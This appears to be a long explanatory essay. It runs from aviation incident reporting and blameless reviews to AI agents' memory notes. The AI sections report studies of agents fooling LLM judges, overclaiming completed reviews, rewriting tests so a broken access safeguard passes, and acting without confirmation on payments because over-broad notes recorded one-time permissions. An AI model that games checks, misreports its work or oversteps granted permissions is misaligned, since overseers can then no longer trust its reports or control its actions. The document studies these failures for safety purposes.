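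Writers also have to believe that the agency will keep its promise. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes a case involving a related FAA program, which lets airlines and others disclose their own violations. A man who claimed immunity under the program's terms had to go to a federal appeals court, which ruled in his favor. The ruling may have reassured later writers, but some will have noticed that he needed a lawyer to defend his claim.

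### Why report counts don't measure danger

The number of voluntary reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. Suppose 1,000 near misses happen in a year and pilots report a tenth of them, or 100. If safety improves and only 800 happen the next year, but pilots report a fifth, the number of reports rises to 160. Someone who looked only at the reports would conclude that flying had become more dangerous.

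Clerical changes can have the same effect, as Moore (1987) showed in *Aviation Safety* for the FAA's counts of near midair collisions. After a strike in 1981, the government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers, and the FAA cited a fall in near-miss reports as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group then found reports in the FAA's regional files that had never reached its database. The FAA raised its counts from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. Near-miss reports had been rising since the strike.

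The corrected counts didn't follow the trend in accidents either. Pilots reported 758 near misses in 1985, more than in 1984, but there were 24 midair collisions that year, the second-lowest total in 20 years. Any encounter counted as a near miss if the pilot believed it was one, however far apart the aircraft were. Collisions are also so rare that their number can rise or fall by chance.

Organizations that collect reports acknowledge the limits of their data. ACSF, a foundation that serves charter and business aviation, noted in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) that the number of reports it received each month fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. It suggested better safety, milder weather and less willingness to report as possible causes. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) says that such data can direct attention to risks but can't yet show how much the risk has changed.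 NASA doesn't verify the reports it receives.

A few reports can point to a serious hazard. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's National Airport, killing 67 people. JDA Solutions' *ABC NEWS' ASRS data revealing, but there's more…* describes a news investigation that found earlier ASRS reports from flight crews there who were surprised by helicopters flying too close. One described a near collision in 2015. These candid reports did not prevent the collision, but ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports, and the right warnings are easier to find after a crash than before it.

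### Separate inquiries for learning and discipline

ASRS avoids the hardest cases by excluding accidents. When people have died, investigators need witnesses to be frank, and the public expects to find out who was responsible. The US military tries to meet both demands by running two investigations.

After a serious aircraft accident, an Air Force safety board looks for the causes to prevent another. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force may not use the protected statements to discipline them, take away their flying status or settle legal claims. This protection is called safety privilege. A second board then prepares a public account, which can support lawsuits and disciplinary cases. It receives physical and recorded evidence from the safety board, such as flight data and photographs of the wreckage, but not the confidential statements or the safety board's reasoning.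 The second board has to interview witnesses again without promising confidentiality.

A pilot can therefore tell the safety board that he misread his altimeter, and decline to tell the second board. Unlike a waiver, this arrangement doesn't forgive him, and the Air Force can still punish him if the flight data show that he broke a rule. He loses nothing by being candid, which is a weaker promise than the FAA's but easier to defend after a fatal crash.

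The evidence that safety privilege makes witnesses more candid is mostly the judgment of investigators who use it. Comparing what the same witnesses told the two boards would test this, but outsiders can't do it because the statements to the safety board are secret. The privilege also depends on people keeping safety findings out of personnel decisions, and a commander who has read the safety board's report can't forget it when he decides whom to promote, even if he never cites it.

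Software companies have tried a less formal approach, the *blameless* review. After a failure such as a website outage, engineers write up what happened and how to prevent a repeat, assuming that everyone acted reasonably given what they knew. They would write that two databases had nearly identical names and that the screen gave no warning, rather than "the engineer carelessly deleted the database". Etsy and Google did much to popularize the practice in the 2010s. Google's book on running large computer systems describes an engineer whose update took down an important service for four minutes before he reversed it. He explained the failure at a company meeting, where colleagues applauded, and he received two small bonuses for how he had handled it.

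The example doesn't show what would have happened to an engineer who hesitated for three hours, because this one fixed the problem within minutes. Much of the published support for blameless reviews comes from companies describing their own practice. Colleagues usually know who made the change, and no outside body enforces the protection, so it depends on managers' good behavior. However, computers log most commands with the time and the user's name. So, as in the Army's exercises, a writer has little to gain by denying what he did and can concentrate on explaining why it seemed right.

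Blameless writing can also become vague. If engineers leave out the decision as well as the name of the person who made it, the next team may read only that "the process failed" and learn nothing it can use. A good review includes the decision and the reasons for it, even when everyone can guess who made it.

### Objections to protecting people who report

Bond thought the original ASRS waiver let people get away with breaking safety rules. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. By his count, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but could not take another 116 because of immunity. That would mean the waiver stopped about a quarter of the FAA's cases against them.

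John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that the FAA had caused much of this damage itself. It had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported an incident, and about 28 percent of the lost cases failed because it hadn't asked in time. In another 40 percent, Burton found problems with the FAA's equipment or procedures. If both percentages refer to Bond's 116 cases, immunity alone stopped about 37 cases in two years. Whether immunity was worth losing those cases depends on how serious the violations were and on how much harm the reports prevented, and neither side could measure the harm prevented.

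The current terms are a better answer to Bond's objection than Burton's. A careless pilot can escape a penalty for an honest mistake, but the FAA can still record the violation, and the waiver won't cover another violation the FAA finds within five years. This is close to the middle course that Levitt and Snyder's model supports for admitted bad news.

Bond also complained that people filed reports just to protect themselves. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Supporters of ASRS admitted that such abuse happened but called it insignificant, citing a check in which only 175 of about 3,300 FAA inquiries to NASA matched a report. A report filed for selfish reasons can still be accurate, and a pilot who describes a confusing clearance to save his license gives other pilots the same warning as one who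 wants to help them. But he has a reason to stress the clearance and play down his own inattention, and since NASA doesn't verify reports, nobody is likely to correct him.

The objection on behalf of victims applies mainly to safety privilege, because ASRS doesn't protect reports of accidents. An injured person or a grieving family may never see the most candid account of what went wrong. The same can happen to a company defending itself in court. In 1973, an Air Force captain was severely injured when he ejected from his aircraft, and he later sued companies that supplied the equipment. One of them asked for the confidential statements that he and the airman responsible for his parachute had given to safety investigators. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that freedom-of-information law did not require the Air Force to release the statements.

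Defenders of the privilege reply that victims still get the public investigation and can question witnesses in court. They also argue that witnesses would not make candid statements without the promise of confidentiality, so ending it would leave victims no better informed and the next crew less safe. This argument is convincing if witnesses tell the safety board more. If they don't, the secrecy harms victims without any benefit. An independent reviewer with access to both sets of statements could check whether witnesses tell the board more without publishing either set, and could tell the family if the public account had left out a known cause.

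## How AI agents' notes are graded and what they contain

A grade can affect an AI agent's notes in two main ways. A reward during training can change how the model writes from then on, and a score stored beside a note after training can change how much a later reader trusts it.

Four studies differ in how the agents' notes were graded, if at all. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, rewarded an agent's notes according to the answer they led to. In *All-in-One Memory* (2026), a second model scored every step. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that grade their own stored work. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, gave agents a memory tool and no reward for using it.

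| Study | What earns the writer a reward | Who reads the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A right answer to the current question, and notes written at suitable moments | The same agent, later in the same question |
| *All-in-One Memory* | A second model's scores for each step on the current question | The same agent, and a model that answers the same question |
| Asadolahi and colleagues | Nothing | The same model, on later tasks |
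| Liang and colleagues | Nothing | The same model, in a later session |

None of the four rewards the writer for how a later task goes. The first two give the reward within the question that the notes are for, so an agent that leaves a dead end out of its notes may well run into it again itself. In the other two, the notes go to a later task, as a handover note does, but that task's outcome doesn't affect the writer. The outcome-graded notes in *Learning What to Remember* are a closer match for a human handover.

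Some of the notes in these studies are self-serving. Others are *overgeneralized*, meaning they present something true of one case as a general rule, and others are merely wrong.

### Rewarding notes through the final answer

Zhang and colleagues' agent answers questions about whole books of up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Its context never holds more than about 20,000 tokens, so the agent has to search the book and read a few passages at a time. When the context fills up, the software starts a new one that contains only the question and the agent's saved notes.

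The first difficulty was getting an agent to write notes at all. GPT-5.5 wrote none on a test set of 337 questions, and another large model, GLM-5.3, wrote no valid notes in 12,000 trial runs. Qwen3-8B, the small model that Zhang and colleagues wanted to train, tended to write the same note twice in a row. They therefore had GLM-5.3 read finished runs and insert the notes the agent should have written, then trained the small model to imitate about 6,000 of these. They told GLM-5.3 to include findings, next steps, and major mistakes or dead ends, so the agent's training began with examples of notes that report failed searches.

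Reinforcement learning came next, with this reward for each run:

R = λ_F·F + F·(Y + λ_M·M + λ_C·[1 − (Y − p)²])

- F is 1 if the answer has the required format and shows no sign of an attempt to fool the judge. Otherwise F is 0 and the run earns nothing.
- Y is 1 if a judge, which is another language model, considers the answer correct.
- M is 1 if every note in the run is valid.
- p is the agent's stated confidence in its answer, from 0 to 1.
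- The λ terms are weights that set how much each part counts.

For its notes to be valid, a run must have at least one in every context except the last, and fewer than five in total. A note can't be the first action in a context or come straight after another note, and no two notes may be more than 80 percent alike in wording. M doesn't compare notes with the book, so an agent could earn this part of the reward with false notes as long as they followed these rules. The Army inspectors who check whether reports arrive on time would also miss false statements in them.

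A note's accuracy affects the agent's reward only through its effect on the answer. The training method compares 16 runs at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and applies the result to every word the agent wrote in that run, including its notes. If eight runs earn 1 and eight earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each successful run gets +1 and each failed run gets −1. Training then makes a false note in a successful run more likely, and a careful note in a run that failed for some other reason less likely. Over thousands of runs, misleading notes should lead to failure more often, so training does discourage them. But it has little effect on false statements that the answer didn't depend on.

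The full system raised the small model's accuracy from 36.9 to 67.8 percent. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the examples and began with reinforcement learning, the agent almost stopped restarting with fresh contexts within about 20 training steps. They think it rarely had a run in which notes helped, so training had little to reinforce and taught it to avoid the tool. People also stop writing reports when they see no use in them, but here the grading itself caused the agent to stop.

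### A fooled judge and an overconfident note

In early experiments, Zhang and colleagues saw "frequent reward hacking" against the judge, though they don't give a count. The agent found ways to score well without answering correctly. They then had software and a separate model screen each answer before it reached the judge. The screening model's instructions list typical tricks, including gibberish, several answers at once, answers too vague to be wrong, and commands telling the judge to mark the answer correct. One trained version still produced a misleading test result, and they then tightened the limit on answer length. For the final results they used a different, larger judge, so that tricks learned against the first one wouldn't inflate the scores.

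All of this happened in final answers. The judge graded those but not the notes, so the agent had no incentive to flatter it in the notes. But the episode shows that this kind of training can teach an agent ways to get higher grades from a model that grades text, and a developer who used such a judge to grade notes should expect the same.

Zhang and colleagues also publish a sample run that contains an overconfident note. The agent was asked where Josiah, a character in the novel *Beyond the Rocks*, travels after his health improves. Its first note gives the wrong author, Marie Corelli instead of Elinor Glyn, but the overconfident note is the third. There the agent wrote that Josiah's voyage to America and his death in New York "have been re-verified" and that nothing remained except to answer. It searched the book for "New York" only after saving this note. It then answered New York, with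 low confidence, and the judge marked it wrong. The software sent the agent back to its first note, and it correctly answered Paris on the second attempt.

The third note is self-serving, since it credits the writer with more checking than the transcript shows. The reward may not be the cause. The agent may instead have copied the confident tone of the example notes without doing the checking behind it. Most of those examples came from runs that ended in a right answer, and GLM-5.3 wrote them with access to the whole run, so their confidence was usually justified. One run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often notes overclaimed before or after training.

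Zhang and colleagues did measure overconfidence in the final answers. Early in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to mark its wrong answers as low confidence, but by the end it marked only about 30 to 40 percent of them that way. The reward does give the agent some incentive to be honest. If the agent has a 40 percent chance of being right, the average of (Y − p)² is 0.25 when it reports medium confidence (p = 0.5) and 0.6 when it reports very high confidence (p = 1). At the largest weight used in the study, 0.25, exaggerating lowers the average reward by 0.35 × 0.25, or about 0.09, while a right answer adds 1. That small penalty is hard to detect among the much larger differences in reward between right and wrong answers. Many of the overconfident errors may also have been sincere.

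### A second model that scores each step

The agent in *All-in-One Memory* answers questions about long conversations between other people. At each step it searches the conversation, adds a note, skips what it found, or stops. A second model then reads the whole run, along with the correct answer and the passages that support it, and scores each step from 1 to 100. Unlike the rules in MEMENTO, these scores depend on whether notes are true. A step that does its job very well gets at least 90. A factual error, or a citation that doesn't support the note's main content, typically lowers the score to between 40 and 59.

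The researchers first trained this grader to imitate fixed rules, such as one that checks whether a note cites the right lines of the conversation. They then trained it to prefer the judgments of a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had read each step in context. In a sample of 100 steps, that model's scores agreed closely with those of human raters.

One pair of runs shows why citation rules weren't enough. The question was what a woman named Caroline saw at a council meeting about adoption. Both runs produced notes that cited the correct line, so both got full marks for their evidence. But one set of notes also described a sign and a building from a different event and cited the same line for them. In another pair, the agent inferred from scenes with two children that a woman named Melanie had two, when she had three. These were plain errors, since the agent was recording other people's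 lives and had no mistake of its own to hide.

A false note lowers the agent's score only a little. The software averages the scores within each type of step, then averages across the types, and assigns the result to every word in the run. If an agent searches, writes two notes and stops, a drop from 90 to 50 on one note lowers the average for notes by 20 points and the overall score by about 7. Training then makes both the accurate note and the false one slightly less likely.

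On the main test, a score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 55.8 to 61.0 after training. The notes also covered more of the relevant evidence. The grader gave them higher scores too, but this is weak evidence that the notes became more accurate, because the agent was trained to raise those scores. The paper doesn't report how many notes contained false statements before and after training.

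A grader that has the correct answer has the same advantage as the observers at the Army's instrumented training centers. Someone reviewing an agent's notes on a real project usually has nothing comparable and would have to judge the notes by how convincing they look.

### Agents that grade their own work

Asadolahi and colleagues studied agents that improve without further training. After each task, the agent stores the question, its answer and a score for how well it did. When a similar question comes up, the software shows it the old entries. Outside tests, nobody knows the right answer when the agent saves an entry, so the agent usually scores its own answer.

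These scores were often too generous. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 percent of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41 percent, and GPT-5.4-mini 54 percent. The tests differed somewhat between companies, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. If the software retrieves entries by score, it will show wrong entries with inflated scores more often. If it retrieves them by similarity alone, the agent still sees the inflated score and trusts the entry more than it should.

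Asadolahi and colleagues measured the second effect on 1,534 questions that required a database query. For each question, the agent saw the four most similar entries. It approved 90 percent of its correct queries but also 76 percent of its wrong ones. If the trusted entries it saw were all correct, it would get about 32 of every 100 queries wrong. It would approve 24 of those, along with 61 of the 68 correct ones, so about 28 percent of the entries it trusted would be wrong. But wrong entries mislead the agent on later questions, which produces more wrong entries. Their model, which includes this feedback, predicts that the share of wrong entries will settle at 45 percent, and they observed 42 percent. The close match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems because they estimated the model's inputs from the same runs, but the observed share was clearly above 28 percent.

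Having a better model re-grade the entries helped little. When GPT-5.4 re-graded Claude Haiku 4.5's factual answers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the truth, and its errors tended to fall where the first model had been too generous. Combining three judges didn't fix this, because they missed many of the same errors. A checker that looked up outside evidence did much better, with a correlation of 0.76 and errors almost unrelated to the first model's bias.

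For the database questions, Asadolahi and colleagues used simpler evidence. They lowered an entry's score if its query failed, returned nothing, or filtered on a name that wasn't in the question. About 90 percent of the entries they flagged were wrong. Accuracy averaged 52.4 percent without memory, 54.0 percent with memory scored by the agent itself, and 56.9 percent with the corrected scores. These averages come from only two orderings of the questions, although the correction helped in both.

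The agent scored its own answers too highly, even though high scores earned it no reward because its weights stayed fixed. The study can't show whether earlier training had taught it to favor its own answers.

### One-time permissions that became standing rules

Liang and colleagues used models as released and gave no reward for notes. They began with 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a simulated user told it to stop asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In one note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

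The user had said this about a routine clean-up. A model compared 599 such notes with the original instructions and rated 93 percent as broader than what the user had said. In another version, the user asked the agent to prioritize speed on the task at hand. In 77 to 99 percent of the resulting notes, depending on the model that wrote them, this request became a standing goal. Only 32 of 575 notes tied it to that task.

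The agents then received their notes at the start of simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as sending a large payment to an unverified account. Each task contained a reason to ask the user or run a check first. The table shows how often agents went ahead without doing either, with and without notes from working with users who had told them to stop asking.

| Model | Tasks | Without memory | With notes |
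|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Everyday tasks where it should ask the user | Under 1% | 79% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Coding tasks where it should ask the user | Under 1% | 81% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Coding tasks where it could run a check itself | Under 1% | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | Everyday tasks where it should ask the user | Under 1% | 58% |
| Opus 4.7 | Coding tasks where it should ask the user | Under 1% | 49% |
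| Sonnet 5 | Batches of approved actions that include a harmful one | 33% | 63% |

Liang and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the problem, so the rates don't predict how often it happens in ordinary use. But the comparison between notes and no notes is fair, and the effect is very large.

Some agents also received the full transcript of the earlier session in place of the note. With transcripts, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 10 to 60 percent of cases, usually less often than with notes. The transcript still contained the to-do file and the other signs that little was at stake, which many notes left out. Because the agents also acted unsafely with transcripts, part of the problem was how they applied what they read.

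In a second experiment, agents repaired failing software tests. In the first ten sessions, the program was correct and locked, and its test was out of date. The right repair was to update the test, and agents often wrote this down as a procedure. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the program had a broken safeguard. In 82 percent of episodes, Sonnet 5 with its notes changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 1 percent with the transcripts and 3 percent with no memory. In one case, the program gave any unknown user the powers of an administrator. Across five models, agents with notes hid this fault in 33 of 60 episodes. In 30 of those, the new test required the program to let an unknown user delete things, so the test would fail if an engineer later repaired the safeguard.

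More capable models weren't reliably safer. On a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes from the legitimate repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 percent. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose only from 18 to 19 percent.

The notes in both experiments are overgeneralized, because they describe something that was right at the time but leave out the conditions that made it right. The altered tests are sanitized records, because engineers read a passing test as a record that a safeguard works, and the agent rewrote these tests to hide a fault. The fault was in someone else's program, though, so the agent wasn't hiding its own mistake.

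Reviewing the notes in advance would not reliably have prevented the harm. Liang and colleagues found that notes rated as broader didn't consistently lead to more unsafe actions, so a reviewer judging notes by their wording could approve some dangerous ones and reject some harmless ones.

### Checking a note before relying on it

A reader with enough time can make up for a bad note by checking the evidence behind it. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) tests which note an agent chooses to check when it can check only one. The agent inherits six one-line notes, each linked to a fuller record. One note describes a discount favorably, but according to its record, the discount lost customers and must not be used again. The experimenters wrote this sanitized note themselves, so it isn't evidence of why an agent might write one.

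In earlier experiments by Nakayashiki, which the study builds on, agents left to choose what to check mostly checked the memories behind the plan they already favored. When an unchecked memory contained a restriction that no longer applied, they followed the restriction in about three-quarters of episodes.

The new study added a line to the memory telling the agent what to verify first, and the wording mattered a great deal for some models. When the line gave only the number of the record to check, Claude Opus 5 checked the right one in 0 of 40 episodes. When the line instead gave a reason, asking for a record that could invalidate a plan the agent wasn't pursuing, Opus 5 checked the right one in all 40. With both the reason and the number, it did so in 0 of 40 episodes in one run and 2 of 40 in another. Giving the reason worked better by 35 percentage points across the first six models tested,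 but by only 7 points across nine others, which didn't meet the standard the study had set in advance.

Checking the right record didn't always lead to a better decision either. In a follow-up where the old record had been replaced, giving the reason led Opus 5 to act on the current record but made Fable 5.1 less likely to do so. Most of these results come from one business scenario, but developers still can't safely assume that every model will act on a warning added to an agent's memory.

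### Whether a grade has made an agent hide its mistakes

None of these studies shows a grade causing an agent to leave its own mistakes out of its notes. Two of them gave the writer no reward, so a reward can't have caused the faults they found. In *All-in-One Memory*, the notes weren't about the agent's own conduct. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because their agent recorded its own searches under a reward, but they didn't measure what it left out. Their reward also gave the agent little incentive to omit mistakes, since no judge graded the notes and the agent itself needed to know which searches had failed.

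A direct test would need a grader who reads the notes and marks the writer down for the mistakes they reveal. Researchers could train one copy of a model under that grader and another under a grader who ignores admitted mistakes, then compare how many known mistakes each copy writes down. This would be much easier with software than with people, because software can log every failed search and command. Zhang and colleagues' method could provide a weaker first check without a new grader. Their example notes include dead ends, so researchers could measure what share of the agent's failed searches appears in its notes before and after reinforcement learning. If the share fell, they would still have to find out whether the agent needed to remember the missing searches.

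## How far the human cases predict AI note writers

People often write records to suit whoever grades them, and developers can now grade agents' notes in much the same ways. This is the main reason to expect that grading could teach an agent to leave its own mistakes out of its notes. How well the human cases predict agents' behavior depends on whether grading can shape records without the fear and ambition that usually come with it in people.

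Grading explains only part of the human evidence. Infosys employees contributed fewer items after the company changed how it awarded points, but a checklist improved nurses' handovers with no change in their rewards. The human cases therefore suggest that grading will distort some agents' notes, but we can't use them to estimate how many.

Training can teach an AI agent to leave damage out of its notes even if the agent has no career to protect. Suppose an agent damages a settings file, and eight copies of it each write a note about the work. Four notes mention the damage and score 0.6, while four leave it out and score 1. The notes that omit the damage score above the average of 0.8, so training makes such notes more likely and notes that mention the damage less likely. This happens whether a copy left the damage out on purpose or lost track of it, because both omissions earn the same reward.

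The disclosure inequality has fewer terms for AI note writers. The writer's concern for the reader (a) isn't part of the reward, and effort (c) matters only if developers penalize long notes. Without these two terms, training favors disclosure when b·r·B + q·P is greater than k.

The argument applies only if the grade depends on the note or on what the note reveals. This includes the case where a grader scores finished code but uses the note to decide where to look for faults. If the note has no effect on the grade, k is zero and training gives the agent no direct reason to leave out its admissions.

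### Evidence from neighboring tasks

In *Honesty Is a Race*, the closest test of this arithmetic, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models to say whether a short program was correct. The answer "buggy" earned a reward r if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail. The answer "correct" earned b without any check. A model could therefore bluff by calling a buggy program "correct" and always receive b, much as a clean log is rewarded if nobody inspects the machine.

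Suppose a model finds a working input with probability p, and the reward is r for an honest answer that passes the check and b for a bluff. Honesty then has the higher expected reward when p·r is greater than b, or equivalently when r/b is greater than 1/p. One model started with p = 0.735, so if the reward for a bluff was 1, the reward for an honest answer that passed had to be more than about 1.36. Bottman and Oblomkov tried seven setups, including logic puzzles and school math. No run with r/b above the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing, and in six setups they found a lower r/b at which every run did.

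Raising the reward for the honest answer eventually backfired. When the reward was three times the threshold, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who heavily rewards admissions could likewise get note writers to admit mistakes they didn't make. But these models were judging someone else's program and could give only two verdicts, whereas a note writer reports on its own work and can also soften an admission.

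An agent may also act on what it believes a grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained copies further on invented documents about what graders reward, then gave the copies coding tasks that could be completed only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that graders reward completion, and 9 percent when they said that graders reward honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 percent.

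These rates come from versions without safety training, not from a released product. But the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run, which suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to what it inferred about the grader. A note writer like this might play down a failure for a reviewer it had never encountered, as an officer does when he guesses his superior's opinion.

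Models can also learn to praise their own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that one model increasingly claimed during training that its answers met the grading criteria, even when the required explanation was missing, and that the judge could give such answers high scores. The paper describes a fix that required the judge to quote supporting text for each criterion. A judge of handover notes could similarly require the log line showing that a test passed.

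### Matching human patterns to training

Each human pattern in the table depends on a condition that developers could reproduce, deliberately or not.

| Human pattern | Condition behind it | Matching condition in AI training | Measurement that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened or missing failures | A reviewer thinks less of the writer for what the record reveals | A grader lowers the score when a note admits a fault | Share of mistakes in the transcript that notes admit, before and after training |
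| Tips that raise the reader's score without helping | The writer shares in a score that differs from the real benefit | The later task's score counts toward the note's reward | The reader's score beside an independent test of the same work, with and without the note |
| Filler | Each entry earns something, whether or not it is useful | A bonus for each valid note | Number of notes per task, and how much readers lose when researchers delete half of them |
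| Neglect | Nobody grades the notes, or nobody reads them | Only the current task earns a reward, or readers ignore the notes | Share of notes that readers open, and the effect of removing them |

Developers already seem to expect filler. Zhang and colleagues rewarded valid notes but limited their number and rejected near-duplicates, so an agent couldn't collect more reward by repeating itself. The agent could still write four different notes that are all useless.

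When readers neglect notes, outcome grades also become less reliable. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) finds that an agent may repeat an operation even though the handover message correctly records it as complete. If the repetition ruins the task, the writer of an accurate note gets a low outcome grade. Over many tasks, good notes should still score higher on average, but the difference shrinks as readers ignore more of what they receive.

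### Where agents differ from people

An agent that reads its own notes later in the same task has less reason to hide anything than an employee does, because it would be misleading itself. This protection disappears when the notes go to a copy working on a different task, unless developers also grade the writer on that copy's result. Honest mistakes are also harder to catch when the writer and reader are the same model, because the reader may accept the false assumption that misled the writer.

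Transcripts encourage candor if graders consult them. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. They also built a detector that reads both the report and the transcript. It scored 93 percent on a measure that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

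A detector like this raises q, the term in the inequality for the chance that someone discovers a concealed mistake. Few human supervisors have anything comparable. Readers can also use the transcript to recover what a note omits. *Handoff Debt* (2026) describes short notes that kept the general story but dropped the exact command or warning the next agent needed. In one case, an agent with the raw record solved a problem that agents with notes did not. Neither use of a transcript helps with something the software never recorded, such as a requirement the agent failed to notice.

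Agents don't get tired or want to go home, which removes two possible reasons for the thin log at Texas City and should make their notes fuller. But agents also stop early without telling anyone. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and report how they had done it. In 774 of 1,140 runs, there was at least one file from which the agent saw no distinctive lines. In 80 percent of those runs, it claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap.

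All the files fitted within the models' context limits, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. The researchers gave no reward and no instruction to conceal anything. The agents may have learned the habit in earlier training or lost track of which files remained.

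Responsibility for the next step may also affect what an agent reports. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the experimenters withdrew a tool that agents needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent across nine deployments. The agents may have confused finishing their own part with finishing the task, a mistake that would be particularly harmful in a handover note. Because the experimenters made both changes together, the result doesn't show which change caused the increase.

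An AI agent in training can write many more graded notes than a person, which makes it more likely to learn to exploit the grader. Suppose one way of phrasing notes raises the average score by 0.02, while scores vary from note to note with a standard deviation of 0.5. Telling that difference from chance takes about 5,000 notes of each kind. A worker who writes one note on each of 250 shifts a year would need 40 years to write them, but a training run can produce that many quickly. A flaw in a scoring rule that is too small for an employee to detect from scores alone could therefore still affect an agent's behavior. Employees can also learn about such flaws in other ways, such as from colleagues who tell them what the boss likes.

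Models learn from text in which people admit mistakes and text in which they hide them, so human norms of honesty could push either way. An agent that starts out candid has some protection, because training can reinforce only the notes it writes. In Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis, the average push from a group of answers is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the chance of an honest answer. This is 0.25 at h = 0.5 and about 0.01 at h = 0.99, so the push toward concealment is about 25 times weaker for an agent that is candid 99 percent of the time than for one that is candid half the time. It still favors concealment, however, and it strengthens as candor declines toward one half.

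### Rewards that depend on later tasks

Outcome grading can give a learner an incentive to influence its own later tasks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learners act on such incentives. They call an incentive present if acting on it would raise performance, and hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

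In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The experimenters credited each choice only with its immediate reward, so the agent should have learned to defect, and simple learners did. But when they trained many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst with copies of the best, the learners often learned to cooperate.

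Writing a careful note involves a similar trade-off, since the writer gives up a little to help whoever comes next. Krueger and colleagues wanted their learners to ignore the future because influence over it can be harmful. A news recommender, for example, could change its readers' interests to make their clicks easier to predict. Developers of note writers want the helpful influence without the harmful kind, but the same notes can carry both. A note such as "The grader never runs the slow tests" may raise later scores as much as a useful warning does.

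Grading each task separately may not be enough to prevent this. The learners sometimes cooperated even when the experimenters compared them on a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is more likely to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Similarly, an agent that habitually leaves tips about the grader will often have inherited some. If developers keep whichever version of an agent scores best while using its own accumulated memory, they may select for those tips without rewarding any note directly.

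The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each choice. It brought cooperation down to near the original level in the simple tests but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. For note writers, context swapping would give each agent's notes to a competing agent. That would also remove the reciprocity that gives people on neighboring shifts a reason to write carefully. Context swapping would probably work less well among copies of one model, because all their rewards train the same model.

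### Paying for confessions

The protection for pilots who report their own mistakes has a close counterpart in AI training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. This design sets k to zero in the inequality and adds a direct reward for disclosure.

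In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. OpenAI's description suggests that this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If so, the model failed to confess about 9 percent of its misbehavior if it misbehaved in half the cases, or 22 percent if it misbehaved in a fifth. OpenAI says most of the failures to confess came from confusion, for example because the model failed to detect its own mistake.

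OpenAI also tested a case in which the model could fool its judge. The task was to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weak model judged both the answer and the confession. The main model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence of some other length, and the judge became worse at detecting the failures. During the same training, the confessions became more accurate, until the model reported nearly all of its failures.

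Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth can be the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10 percent chance of passing, while a cheat has a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. A confession that hides the cheating might also succeed 50 percent of the time, but a model that admits to cheating can show the judge how it cheated. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, the honest confession earns more reward on average.

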